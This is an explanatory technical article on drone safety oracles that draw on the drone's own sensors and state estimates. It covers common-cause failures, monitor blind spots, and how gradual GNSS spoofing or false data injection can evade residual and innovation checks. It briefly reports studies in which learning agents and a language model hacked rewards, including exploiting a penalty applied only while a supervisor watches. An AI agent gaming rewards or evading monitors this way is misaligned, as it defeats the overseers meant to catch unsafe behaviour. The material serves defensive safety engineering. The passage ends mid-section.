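# Safety oracles that share a drone's own sensors and state estimates

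## What a safety oracle checks and where its inputs come from

A safety oracle checks whether a drone's flight broke a safety rule. Developers use oracles to score test flights and to compare successive versions of the flight software, and the same kind of check can run on board during flight. An oracle's data usually come from the drone's own satellite positioning, motion sensors and cameras, so an error in the data can cause both the flight software and the oracle to produce wrong results.

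When a drone carries a parcel from a depot to a house three kilometres away with no pilot watching, it matters to the people who live underneath whether it stayed inside its geofence and kept its distance from people. A geofence is a boundary, set in coordinates, that the drone must not cross. More and more flights will raise these questions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has until December 7, 2026 to issue its final rule on routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

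### Agent, reward, oracle and monitor

The agent is the software that chooses the drone's movements. In reinforcement learning, it improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to get more of it. For the delivery drone, the reward might be 100 points for a parcel on the right doorstep, minus one point for every second in the air. That reward includes no penalty for flying over the school playground on the shortest route. Developers can add one, but they will leave something else out, and training pushes the agent towards whatever increases the reward.

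This is why a separate check is useful. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of a set of small grid-based test worlds two scores: a reward that the agent receives, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. In one world, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. The two learning agents tested became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the same worlds. In the supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, each with a maximum of about 40.

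A hidden score is most useful as a warning when developers keep it out of training. Let $\hat{J}$ be the agent's result under the reward and $J$ its result under an independent assessment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) identifies the warning sign as a training step that raises $\hat{J}$ and lowers $J$. If developers use the oracle's verdict as the reward, $\hat{J}$ and $J$ become the same measure and cannot diverge. For this reason, the safety experiments in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used a strong judge model only for evaluation.

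Keeping the oracle out of the reward does not by itself make $J$ independent. In a gridworld, the hidden score is exact because the program that computes it also stores the true position of every object. No program has those positions for a drone flying over a real street, so the oracle needs another source of position data, and the easiest one to use is the drone itself.

A monitor is a safety oracle that runs during the flight and can trigger a response. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the open-source autopilot can respond to a geofence breach by issuing a warning, hovering, returning, landing or cutting off the motors. Control engineers use a broader term for this arrangement, run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a separately designed filter between the main controller and the vehicle that checks the vehicle's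 state and intervenes when necessary. An oracle that scores a recorded flight has more time than a monitor and can use data that arrived late, but it can apply the same rules.

### The two rules as formulas

Write $\hat{p}_t$ for the drone's estimated position at time $t$ and $F$ for the region it may fly in. The signed distance $d_F(\hat{p}_t)$ is the distance from that position to the nearest part of the fence, counted as positive inside the region and negative outside. The flight passes the geofence rule if

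$$\min_t \, d_F(\hat{p}_t) \ge m$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. Fences can have awkward shapes. PX4's *Geofence* allows several polygons and circles at once, each either an area to stay inside or an area to stay out of; for the second sort the sign flips, and the oracle takes the smallest value over all of them. Some implementations do without the distance and look for a crossing. The monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), written for an autonomous aircraft, draws a line from the vehicle's last position to its current one and computes whether that line cuts a side of the fence.

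The margin exists because a drone cannot stop instantly. A multicopter at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. PX4 users are meant to start from this distance when they set up an inner warning fence. At 12 m/s and 3 m/s², it is 24 metres, before allowing for a tailwind or position uncertainty.

For the second rule, let $\hat{Q}_t$ be the set of estimated positions of all people known to the oracle at time $t$. Separation is the distance between the drone and a person, obstacle or other aircraft, and the flight passes if

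$$\min_t \, \min_{\hat{q} \in \hat{Q}_t} \lVert \hat{p}_t - \hat{q} \rVert \ge r$$

with $r$ the smallest distance allowed. A yearly software-testing contest, the UAV Testing Competition, applies a rule of this form to obstacles in simulation. Under the 2025 rules a flight counted as dangerous if the drone came within 1.5 metres of any obstacle at any moment, as *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) reports. Contestants place box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres, and according to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) the smallest clearance also determines how critical a test is.

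In the contest, the test file lists every obstacle. On a street, $\hat{Q}_t$ contains only the people a sensor has detected. If $\hat{Q}_t$ is empty, the oracle has no distance to compare with $r$, so it passes the flight.

Suppose the smallest distances logged on the delivery flight are 8 metres to the fence, against a margin of 5, and 14 metres to the nearest known person, against a limit of 10. The flight passes both checks. But every quantity with a hat in the two formulas is an estimate, so the verdict can be no more reliable than those estimates.

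### From the sensors to the verdict

The position begins with a GNSS receiver, which uses GPS or other satellite positioning systems. By default, PX4's navigation software accepts the receiver's data only if, among other tests, the receiver has at least six satellites and reports a horizontal error below 3 metres (one standard deviation). The receiver itself supplies this error figure, which is typically about 0.8 metres.

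Between satellite fixes the drone relies on inertial sensors: gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers. *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes the calculation. The software adds up the rotation rates to get the drone's attitude (its orientation in space), uses the attitude to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down, corrects for gravity, then adds up the accelerations to get velocity and the velocities to get position. Small errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² puts the position out by 90 metres after one minute. Working out a position by adding up measured motion is called odometry, and the motion can also be measured with cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). Errors in camera and lidar odometry also accumulate, but usually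 more slowly. A barometer gives height from air pressure.

A state estimator merges the sensor readings into one state estimate, which consists of the drone's computed position, height, velocity and attitude. The estimator can only approximate the true state, and *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024), a security study of drone software, includes this limit in its definition.

The usual estimator is a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It predicts where the drone should be by now, and when a measurement arrives it moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement. How far depends on which of the two has the smaller expected error. Say the prediction puts the drone 100 metres along its route with an expected error of 2 metres, and GNSS puts it at 103 metres with an expected error of 1 metre. The filter squares the errors and gives the measurement a weight of 4/(4+1),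 or 0.8:

$$\hat{x} = 100 + 0.8 \times (103 - 100) = 102.4 \text{ metres}$$

The new expected error is about 0.9 metres, smaller than either of the two expected errors used to calculate it. The filter bases this figure on assumptions about its sensors and does not compare its estimate with the drone's real position.

PX4's filter uses inertial data only for prediction and corrects the prediction with data from GNSS, the barometer, range finders and vision. A barometer drifts as the weather and its own temperature change, so the filter uses GNSS height, where available, to estimate and remove the drift. By default, the height estimate outdoors also follows GNSS over the long run. An oracle that reads "barometric" height from the filter's output therefore gets a value that has already been corrected using GNSS.

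Information about people comes from a different source, an object detector, which is nearly always a neural network. The detector takes camera images or lidar points and returns a list of objects, each with a type, a place in the image and a confidence value. Software drops objects whose confidence is below a threshold and converts the rest into positions. Replacing the detector with something simpler is hard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that a plain laser range sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, so a system built on it has to react to everything in the same way.

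The conversion into positions has a useful side effect. If the camera and a range finder give the person's place relative to the drone as a vector $z$, and $\hat{R}$ is the rotation for the drone's estimated attitude, the person's position on the map is $\hat{q} = \hat{p} + \hat{R}z$. Subtract the drone's position again and what remains is

$$\lVert \hat{p} - \hat{q} \rVert = \lVert \hat{R}z \rVert = \lVert z \rVert$$

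The error in $\hat{p}$ cancels. A drone whose satellite position is off by 30 metres can still measure its distance to a pedestrian correctly if it detects the pedestrian. The error does not cancel if the pedestrian's position comes from a different source, such as a phone or a camera on the ground.

In the last step of the chain, the oracle puts values into its formulas. The geofence check in the PX4 autopilot, listed in the *Geofence Class Reference*, takes the drone's global position, its GPS position and the home position as inputs, so all its information about where the drone is comes from the drone. More elaborate monitors also depend on the drone's own estimates. The one in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) looks up the probability that the system will avoid unsafe states over the next few time steps, given the state estimate and the controller's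 command. It can use either a single best estimate or the estimator's whole probability distribution. The distribution is better when its spread reflects the real uncertainty. But if the estimator reports a narrow spread around a wrong position, the monitor uses both the wrong position and the narrow spread.

Ferreira and colleagues write that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often take the reliability of the state estimate for granted. That was more reasonable for the older machines they describe. On a factory robot, for example, a monitor can check the rule "must not collide with a human" by comparing the braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle, and the laser signal has an obvious meaning. If a monitor relies instead on a neural network's list of pedestrians, that list also needs to be checked.

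### What the agent and the oracle can share

The chain has at least seven places where the agent and the oracle may draw on the same thing.

| Shared item | What both then use | How one error reaches both |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor | One GNSS receiver, one camera | A satellite signal bounces off a building and shifts the position |
| State estimator | One filter's output | The filter trusts a drifting sensor too much |
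| Object detector | One list of people | The network misses someone in deep shade |
| Map | Fence corners, buildings, home position | Somebody enters a corner of the fence wrongly |
| Coordinate frame | One reference for height or location | Software takes height above the ellipsoid for height above sea level |
| Clock | One set of time stamps | At 15 m/s, an error of 0.2 seconds misplaces the drone by 3 metres |
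| Settings | Noise values, thresholds, delays | A high confidence threshold discards faint detections |

The inputs in the lower rows are easy to overlook because they are not sensors, and adding a second sensor does not correct them. The ellipsoid in the fifth row is the smooth mathematical figure of the Earth that GNSS uses. In some places it lies tens of metres above or below sea level, and an older edition of the autopilot's manual, PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, describes a setting for which of the two the geofence uses. It also describes a setting for how many consecutive position readings must fall outside the fence before the software declares a breach. If an evaluator copies that number into the scoring oracle, an excursion too short to reach it will be missing from both the flight record and the score.

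Separate hardware helps with some faults. In the NASA paper *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues observe that commercial geofences typically share the autopilot's processor, operating system and sensors, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. Moving the geofence to its own processor, with code written by a different team, keeps it running if the autopilot crashes, but every row of the table is unchanged if the new processor still gets its position, list of people and map from the autopilot.

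Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes two supposedly separate systems fail together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, give the example of a sensor and its guard that rely on a similar input data stream. They want an analysis of how separate the two are in both function and architecture. Even a second satellite receiver of a different make may not prevent a common-cause failure, since satellite signals share weaknesses such as reflection and shadowing, as Dill and colleagues note.

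A safety oracle can share some of the drone's inputs without sharing all of them. PX4 lets the user choose whether the geofence uses the estimated position or reads the GPS receiver directly. Reading the receiver directly bypasses the estimator, so the geofence can reveal a faulty estimate, but it still can't detect a bad satellite fix. PX4 can also run several estimators in parallel. These use different combinations of inertial sensors and magnetometers (electronic compasses), but they all take their satellite position from whichever receiver the autopilot has selected.

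The two rules also depend on different inputs. The geofence rule does not use the object detector, and the separation rule does not need GNSS because it is computed from the relative vector $z$. An oracle that had its own satellite-free positioning but used the drone's list of pedestrians would check the geofence independently, while its separation check would depend fully on the drone.

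## Why a shared input hides its own failure

Suppose the delivery drone's satellite receiver places it 30 metres too far towards the inside of the fence. The planned route runs 8 metres inside. The autopilot steers until the estimated position lies on the route, which puts the real drone 22 metres outside the fence, over the playground. The log records the same wrong estimate, so it shows an ordinary flight 8 metres inside.

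### Two flights with the same record

Let $w$ stand for everything that physically happens on a flight, and let $y = g(w)$ be the record, meaning all the readings, estimates and detections that the oracle can use. The oracle's verdict is some function $V(y)$. Now take a safe flight $w_0$ and an unsafe flight $w_1$ that leave the same record, so that $g(w_0) = g(w_1)$. It follows that

$$V(g(w_0)) = V(g(w_1))$$

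An oracle that reads only $y$ has to pass both flights or fail both, whatever its rule or processor. If it passes them, it misses a breach, and if it fails them, it rejects a safe flight. Deciding partly at random does not help, because the oracle still fails each flight with the same probability.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that, in physical systems with linear equations, an error can stay hidden only in this way from a monitor that knows the system perfectly and reads noiseless sensors. An attack is undetectable exactly when the sensor readings under attack match readings that the system could produce in normal operation, possibly from a different starting state. "Attack" here covers ordinary component failure as well as sabotage, because their equations treat both as unknown inputs. Their examples are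 power grids and a water network, where they construct an attack that steals water from a reservoir undetected.

If the agent reads the same $y$, it cannot tell the two flights apart either, and it will fly $w_1$ as confidently as $w_0$. This is a shared blind spot, a failure that neither the agent nor the oracle can detect because both depend on the same faulty input. To remove it, the oracle needs another reading that differs between $w_0$ and $w_1$. That reading can be crude. In this case, a camera on the playground fence that registers only whether a drone is overhead would be enough.

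### When the records are similar but not identical

Real sensors are noisy, so the same flight flown twice leaves two slightly different records. Write $P_0$ for the probability distribution of records from safe flights and $P_1$ for the distribution from unsafe ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set $S$ of records:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \max_S \, \lvert P_1(S) - P_0(S) \rvert$$

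It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Every oracle has a set of records on which it fails the flight. Call that set $S$. Then $P_1(S)$ is the oracle's detection rate and $P_0(S)$ is its false-alarm rate, and the definition gives at once

$$P_1(S) \le P_0(S) + \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

If the distance is 0.03 and the developers tolerate false alarms on 2% of safe flights, the oracle catches at most 5% of unsafe flights.

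Further processing cannot raise the limit. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a paper on numerical algorithms, states the standard result behind this, the data processing inequality. Applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the total variation distance between them. A larger neural network, a smoother filter or a vote among ten oracles is still a function of the record. Processing can lower the limit, though, by losing information. A log that keeps only the state estimate may omit a change in satellite signal strength that would have distinguished the two flights, so an oracle that reads raw data can have a higher limit than one that reads the filter's output.

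Averaging more readings from the same receiver reduces random error but does not remove a constant offset. Suppose one position reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the oracle must distinguish a drone 1 metre inside the fence from a drone 2 metres outside. The distance between the two distributions is 0.38. With 5% false alarms, the bound limits the detection rate to 43%, and the best possible threshold achieves 26%. If the oracle averages 25 readings with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 metres and the distance between the distributions rises to 0.99. Errors in successive satellite fixes are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller. But if a fault shifts every reading from the outside drone 3 metres inwards, the two distributions coincide, and the distance between them stays at 0 however many readings the oracle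 averages.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

Engineers who suspect bad data usually check whether the measurements agree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed which errors pass such a check. A grid's control centre works out the condition of the network from meter readings, much as a drone works out its position from sensors, and the usual simplified model is

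$$y = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ unknown quantities, such as the drone's coordinates and height, and $y$ is a list of $m$ measurements. The matrix $H$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and converts any state into the readings that perfect sensors would give. The list $e$ holds the measurement errors. The software chooses the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors:

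$$\hat{x} = (H^{\mathsf T} W H)^{-1} H^{\mathsf T} W y$$

$W$ is a diagonal matrix of these weights, each of which is one divided by the variance of a sensor's error. The residual $y - H\hat{x}$ is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software reports that some measurement is bad.

Now add an error $a$ to the readings, and suppose that it has the form $a = Hc$ for some list $c$ of $n$ numbers. In other words, the readings change exactly as they would if the true state had changed by $c$. Putting $y + Hc$ into the formula for the estimate gives $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

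$$(y + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = y - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate is wrong by $c$ and the residual is the same as before. Since $c$ can be any size, so can the error.

If a drone has three satellite receivers that measure the same coordinate, $H$ is a column of three ones. With readings of 100.2, 99.9 and 100.2 metres and equal weights, the estimate is 100.1 and the residuals are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. If only the first receiver develops a 30-metre error, the estimate becomes 110.1 and the residuals become 20.1, −10.2 and −9.9, which any sensible threshold would catch. If all three readings shift by 30 metres, the estimate becomes 130.1 but the residuals do not change. Spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as real, can shift all three readings at once.

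If a drone has one receiver and no other source of position, comparing the position estimate with the receiver's reading cannot reveal an error. There are as many unknowns as measurements, so the estimate fits the reading perfectly and the residual is zero even when the reading is wrong.

The attack is difficult on a power grid because the attacker must know $H$ and control the right meters, although Liu and colleagues found in simulation that 10 of the 1,122 meters on their largest test grid were usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. A drone can have the same pattern of error without an attacker. When every measurement of a coordinate comes from one source, a fault in that source shifts them all together, so the error has the form $Hc$.

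### How dependence multiplies joint misses

The cases so far are all-or-nothing. Usually the agent and the oracle share some causes of failure and not others, and the useful quantity is how often they fail together. Suppose each misses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of hazards, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two kinds of miss (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide). From the definition of correlation, the fraction that both miss is

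$$P(\text{both miss}) = \varepsilon^2 + \rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the formula gives these values.

| Correlation | Hazards missed by both, per million | Chance that the oracle misses a hazard the agent has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

If a drone and its safety oracle each miss 1% of hazards and their errors are independent, both will miss the same hazard in 0.01% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 0.5%, fifty times as many, although each system is as accurate as before. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few tests would detect, doubles the rate of joint misses. These correlations are illustrative. The true value may be close to 1 for errors in a shared input and close to 0 for errors in planning.

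Two systems' misses can be correlated even if the systems share no components. Suppose 90% of hazards are easy and neither system ever misses them. The other 10% occur in glare or heavy rain, where each system misses one in ten, independently of the other. Each system then misses 1% of all hazards, but both miss the same hazard in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent overall, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

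Reliability engineers have a standard way of accounting for shared failures, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate $\lambda$ of each of two similar components into $(1-\beta)\lambda$ for failures that affect only that component and $\beta\lambda$ for failures that affect both together, so $\beta$ is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material by Rausand and Lundteigen from a Norwegian university, gives the example of two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe opening. If solids plug the opening, both sensors stop registering the pressure, even if both are in working order.

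For two sensors either of which is enough to prevent an accident, the average probability that both are out of action when needed is approximately

$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the time between the inspections that reveal hidden failures. Take a sensor that fails unnoticed once in 50,000 hours on average, with an inspection every 1,000 hours. Then $\lambda\tau$ is 0.02, and one sensor alone is out of action 1% of the time. Two fully independent sensors would both be out 0.013% of the time. With $\beta$ at 10%, the figure is 0.011% from separate failures plus 0.1% from common ones, or 0.111% in total. The common cause accounts for nine-tenths of the risk, so making the separate failures rarer would hardly help.

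Adding a third sensor and requiring two of the three to work leaves the common-cause term at 0.1%, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every sensor at once. This simplification overstates the risk for large groups. The values of $\beta$ are also uncertain. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses a 37-question checklist to estimate $\beta$ at 1% to 10% for sensors, but Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that the questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained. Those percentages apply to physically separate sensors. If an oracle reads the agent's own GNSS receiver, every failure of that receiver affects both the oracle and the agent, so $\beta$ is 100% for receiver faults.

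### Separately written programs that fail together

A development team might seek independence by having other people write the oracle. In N-version programming, which takes this idea furthest, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority result is used. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*).

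Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

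Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, which is a tenth of the actual number and about 100 standard deviations below it.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Geofence code consists largely of such geometry, with similar special cases where a flight path touches a corner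 of the fence or runs along a side.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students disputed the result. They argued that the programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined study at UCLA had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, as many had in their own programs, sometimes from unrelated parts of the code. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to UCLA's and included one of the critics, and which also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

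The reply seems right on the narrow point, which was all that Knight and Leveson had asserted. Their data still show a large benefit from the method. In their published comparison, a single version failed on average 700 times per million cases, while a majority vote of three versions failed 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once per million cases, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of around 40. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

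N-version programming used to be limited by cost, since ten versions cost roughly ten times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. A drone company could now generate twenty geofence oracles in an afternoon, and comparing their outputs might well expose geometry errors in individual versions. In the 1986 experiment, though, every version received the same correct input, and the joint failures came only from the difficulty of the problem. Twenty fault-free oracles that receive the same wrong position will agree with one another, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

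### Errors that a shared-input oracle still catches

A shared-input oracle is still useful for every unsafe flight in which the data were correct. If an agent crosses a playground because its reward omits the playground, the log records the crossing correctly, and the oracle marks the flight as unsafe under its geofence rule. The oracle can also catch a planner that cuts a corner, a controller that overshoots in a gust, or an agent that carries on after the detector reports a pedestrian 6 metres away. In all these cases, the oracle has the correct positions and only needs to apply the rule that was broken.

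Rules of this kind also suit formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a stated property. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, observe that these methods have worked well for decisions, including avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules, because engineers can state precisely what a correct decision is. Perception is harder to verify because a proof would need a mathematical model of the physical surroundings. So a team can have strong evidence that its oracle applies the rules correctly and still know little about whether the oracle's inputs are accurate.

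Some input failures are visible in the record. If the receiver loses its fix, or the recorded position jumps 400 metres in a second, the record no longer resembles that of a safe flight.

The oracle's count can mislead a team that uses it to measure safety. If 1,000 flights include 10 real breaches, 6 from bad planning and 4 from position errors that leave a normal-looking record, the oracle reports 6. The developers fix the causes of all 6, and on the next 1,000 flights the oracle reports none, although the 4 breaches from position errors still occur. A developer reading the log could conclude that position errors never cause breaches, because the oracle has never recorded one that they caused. Tests in a simulator that supplies perfect positions can mislead in the same way. The oracle may catch every breach in the simulator, and a developer could assume that its detection rate is 100% on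 real flights too, when it is actually 60%.

### What physics and consistency checks can restore

The laws of motion make identical records harder to produce. A false position should conflict with the accelerometers, the barometer or the drone's motion a second earlier, and a good oracle would detect the conflict. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare a static monitor, which checks only whether readings taken at the same moment agree, with a dynamic monitor, which also uses the system's equations of motion. The static monitor misses every measurement error of the form $Hc$. The dynamic monitor misses an error only if it also fits the equations of motion at every instant, which is much harder to achieve.

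A GNSS error can go undetected even when a drone's safety oracle has accurate accelerometers alongside its one GNSS receiver. Accelerometers measure changes in velocity, so they can't reveal a position error that is constant or grows at a constant speed. A false drift of half a metre per second adds up to 30 metres in a minute, but the readings match those of a drone that had that extra velocity from the start.

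Knowing the drone's starting state helps a monitor detect some faults. For example, if the drone is standing still on a surveyed pad and its receiver shows it drifting, the monitor can tell that the receiver is wrong. But *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) proves that some errors stay undetectable even when the monitor knows the starting state completely. The effects of these errors on the readings look like the response of a system that started from zero.

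Sensor noise lets more errors go undetected. If the accelerometer may be off by 0.05 m/s², a false drift can build up to 90 metres within a minute, and accelerometer error could explain the whole discrepancy. More generally, Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an error compatible with the expected noise can escape detection even if a noiseless monitor would have caught it. The same limit applies when the state estimator compares each new measurement with its prediction.

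A monitor can also add a small, random test signal to the drone's commands and check that the response appears in the sensor readings. This exposes someone who replays an old recording of the sensors. It doesn't reveal the worst-case errors in a linear system, because the response to the test signal adds to the readings and leaves the error hidden.

A second measurement of the same quantity restores detection. Power engineers distinguish critical measurements, which nothing else can check, from redundant ones. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers made critical measurements redundant by installing additional instruments, called phasor measurement units, so that a bad reading showed up in the residual again. On the drone, a lidar matched against a map of the street could provide the second measurement. A GNSS error of 30 metres would then make the GNSS position disagree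 with the lidar position, and an error could go undetected only if it shifted both by the same amount.

A disagreement between two sources may not show which one is wrong. Antonante and colleagues adapt an old theory of self-testing computers to this problem. Modules check one another, and a system can always identify up to $t$ faulty modules only if it has at least $2t+1$ modules and each is checked by at least $t$ others. Their example has five modules in a ring, each checking the next. One fault can always be identified, but two may not be. If module 5 reports a fault in module 1 and module 2 reports a fault in module 3, the faulty modules could be 1 and 3, or they could be 1 and 2, with module 2 wrongly reporting a fault in module 3.

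The theory is based on the number of faulty modules, but a common cause can make several fail at once. A map-matching module that uses GNSS to decide which part of the map to search may fail together with the GNSS module. If these are two of the three voting modules, they will agree with each other and outvote the correct one. An engineer therefore has to count independent sources rather than modules.

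Missed people are the hardest failures to catch by checking the data for consistency. The laws of motion connect the drone's current position to its position a second ago, so the oracle can sometimes detect a false position. A tracker can detect that a pedestrian who was in one camera frame is missing from the next. But if the detector never reported a person standing in deep shade, the drone's equations of motion can't reveal that person, and every reading in the log is consistent with an empty street.

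## Position errors that a geofence oracle cannot see

The geofence rule needs only the drone's position and the fence, but an error in either can make the oracle pass a flight that left the permitted area. Position errors build up in odometry and can also come from false satellite signals. The fence is in the wrong place if someone enters its position or direction incorrectly.

### Fifteen metres inside, five metres outside

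Suppose the delivery drone flies 2 kilometres between tall buildings, where its satellite receiver gets no usable fix. It navigates by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with inertial sensor readings. The edge of the permitted area runs parallel to the route, 15 metres to one side, and the oracle requires a margin of 5 metres.

The error in odometry grows with the distance flown. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization matters too*, modelled how fast a drone can safely fly among obstacles. They represent the error as a sideways deviation

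$$\Delta y = e\,\Delta x$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance flown forwards, and they use 0.01 as a typical value of $e$. A heading error of 0.57 degrees would have the same effect. Their model applies this rate over the few metres between seeing an obstacle and passing it. Over 2 kilometres real drift wanders, so a steady 1% to one side is a simple bad case and not a forecast.

The autopilot keeps the estimated position on the route, so if the estimate drifts away from the fence, the real drone moves the same distance towards the fence.

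| Distance flown | Position error | Estimated distance to fence | True distance to fence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 15 m inside | 15 m inside | Pass |
| 1,000 m | 10 m | 15 m inside | 5 m inside | Pass |
| 1,500 m | 15 m | 15 m inside | On the fence | Pass |
| 2,000 m | 20 m | 15 m inside | 5 m outside | Pass |

At 12 m/s, the drone spends the last 42 seconds outside the permitted area. The oracle passes the flight because it computes $d_F(\hat{p}) = 15$, which is above the threshold of 5, but the true value at the end is $d_F(p) = -5$.

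The effect of a position error depends on its direction as well as its size. An error along the route does not change the distance to a fence at the side, though it can make the drone turn too late. If a 20-metre error is equally likely to point in any horizontal direction, it puts this drone outside the fence 23% of the time.

An oracle can allow for drift by increasing the margin with the distance flown $L$:

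$$d_F(\hat{p}) \ge m + eL$$

After 2 kilometres the rule requires a margin of 25 metres, so the oracle fails the flight. It also fails every other flight that ends 15 metres inside the fence by the drone's own estimate, including the many that really were inside. In a corridor 40 metres wide, even a drone that flies down the middle fails after 1.5 kilometres. The rule protects people only if 1% is an upper limit, and odometry can drift faster over water or fresh snow, where the camera has little to track.

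Satellite fixes stop the position error from growing. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) describes GPS as essential for correcting odometry drift on long flights, even with a stereo camera on board. The size of the error then depends on the receiver and on the filter's rule for accepting fixes.

### The innovation test

Before a Kalman filter uses a measurement, it usually checks whether the measurement is plausible. The difference between the measured position $z$ and the predicted position $\hat{z}$ is called the innovation:

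$$\nu = z - \hat{z}$$

Both numbers have errors, so some difference is normal. If the errors are independent, the expected size of the innovation is

$$\sigma_\nu = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{meas}}^2}$$

and the filter accepts the measurement if $\lvert\nu\rvert / \sigma_\nu$ is below a limit, the gate. In the earlier example, the filter predicted 100 metres with an expected error of 2 metres, and GNSS gave 103 metres with an expected error of 1 metre. The innovation is 3 metres, its expected size is 2.24 metres, and the ratio is 1.3. With a gate of 5, the filter would accept any fix within 11.2 metres of the prediction. A sudden 30-metre jump gives a ratio of 13.4, and the filter rejects it.

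A gradual error can pass the same test indefinitely. Suppose the error in the satellite fixes grows by $\delta$ at each update, and the filter moves its estimate by a fraction $K$ of each innovation. At the next update, the filter has corrected $K\nu$ of the old difference and the fixes have moved by another $\delta$, so

$$\nu_{k+1} = (1-K)\,\nu_k + \delta$$

The innovation stops growing when it reaches $\delta/K$. The position error keeps growing.

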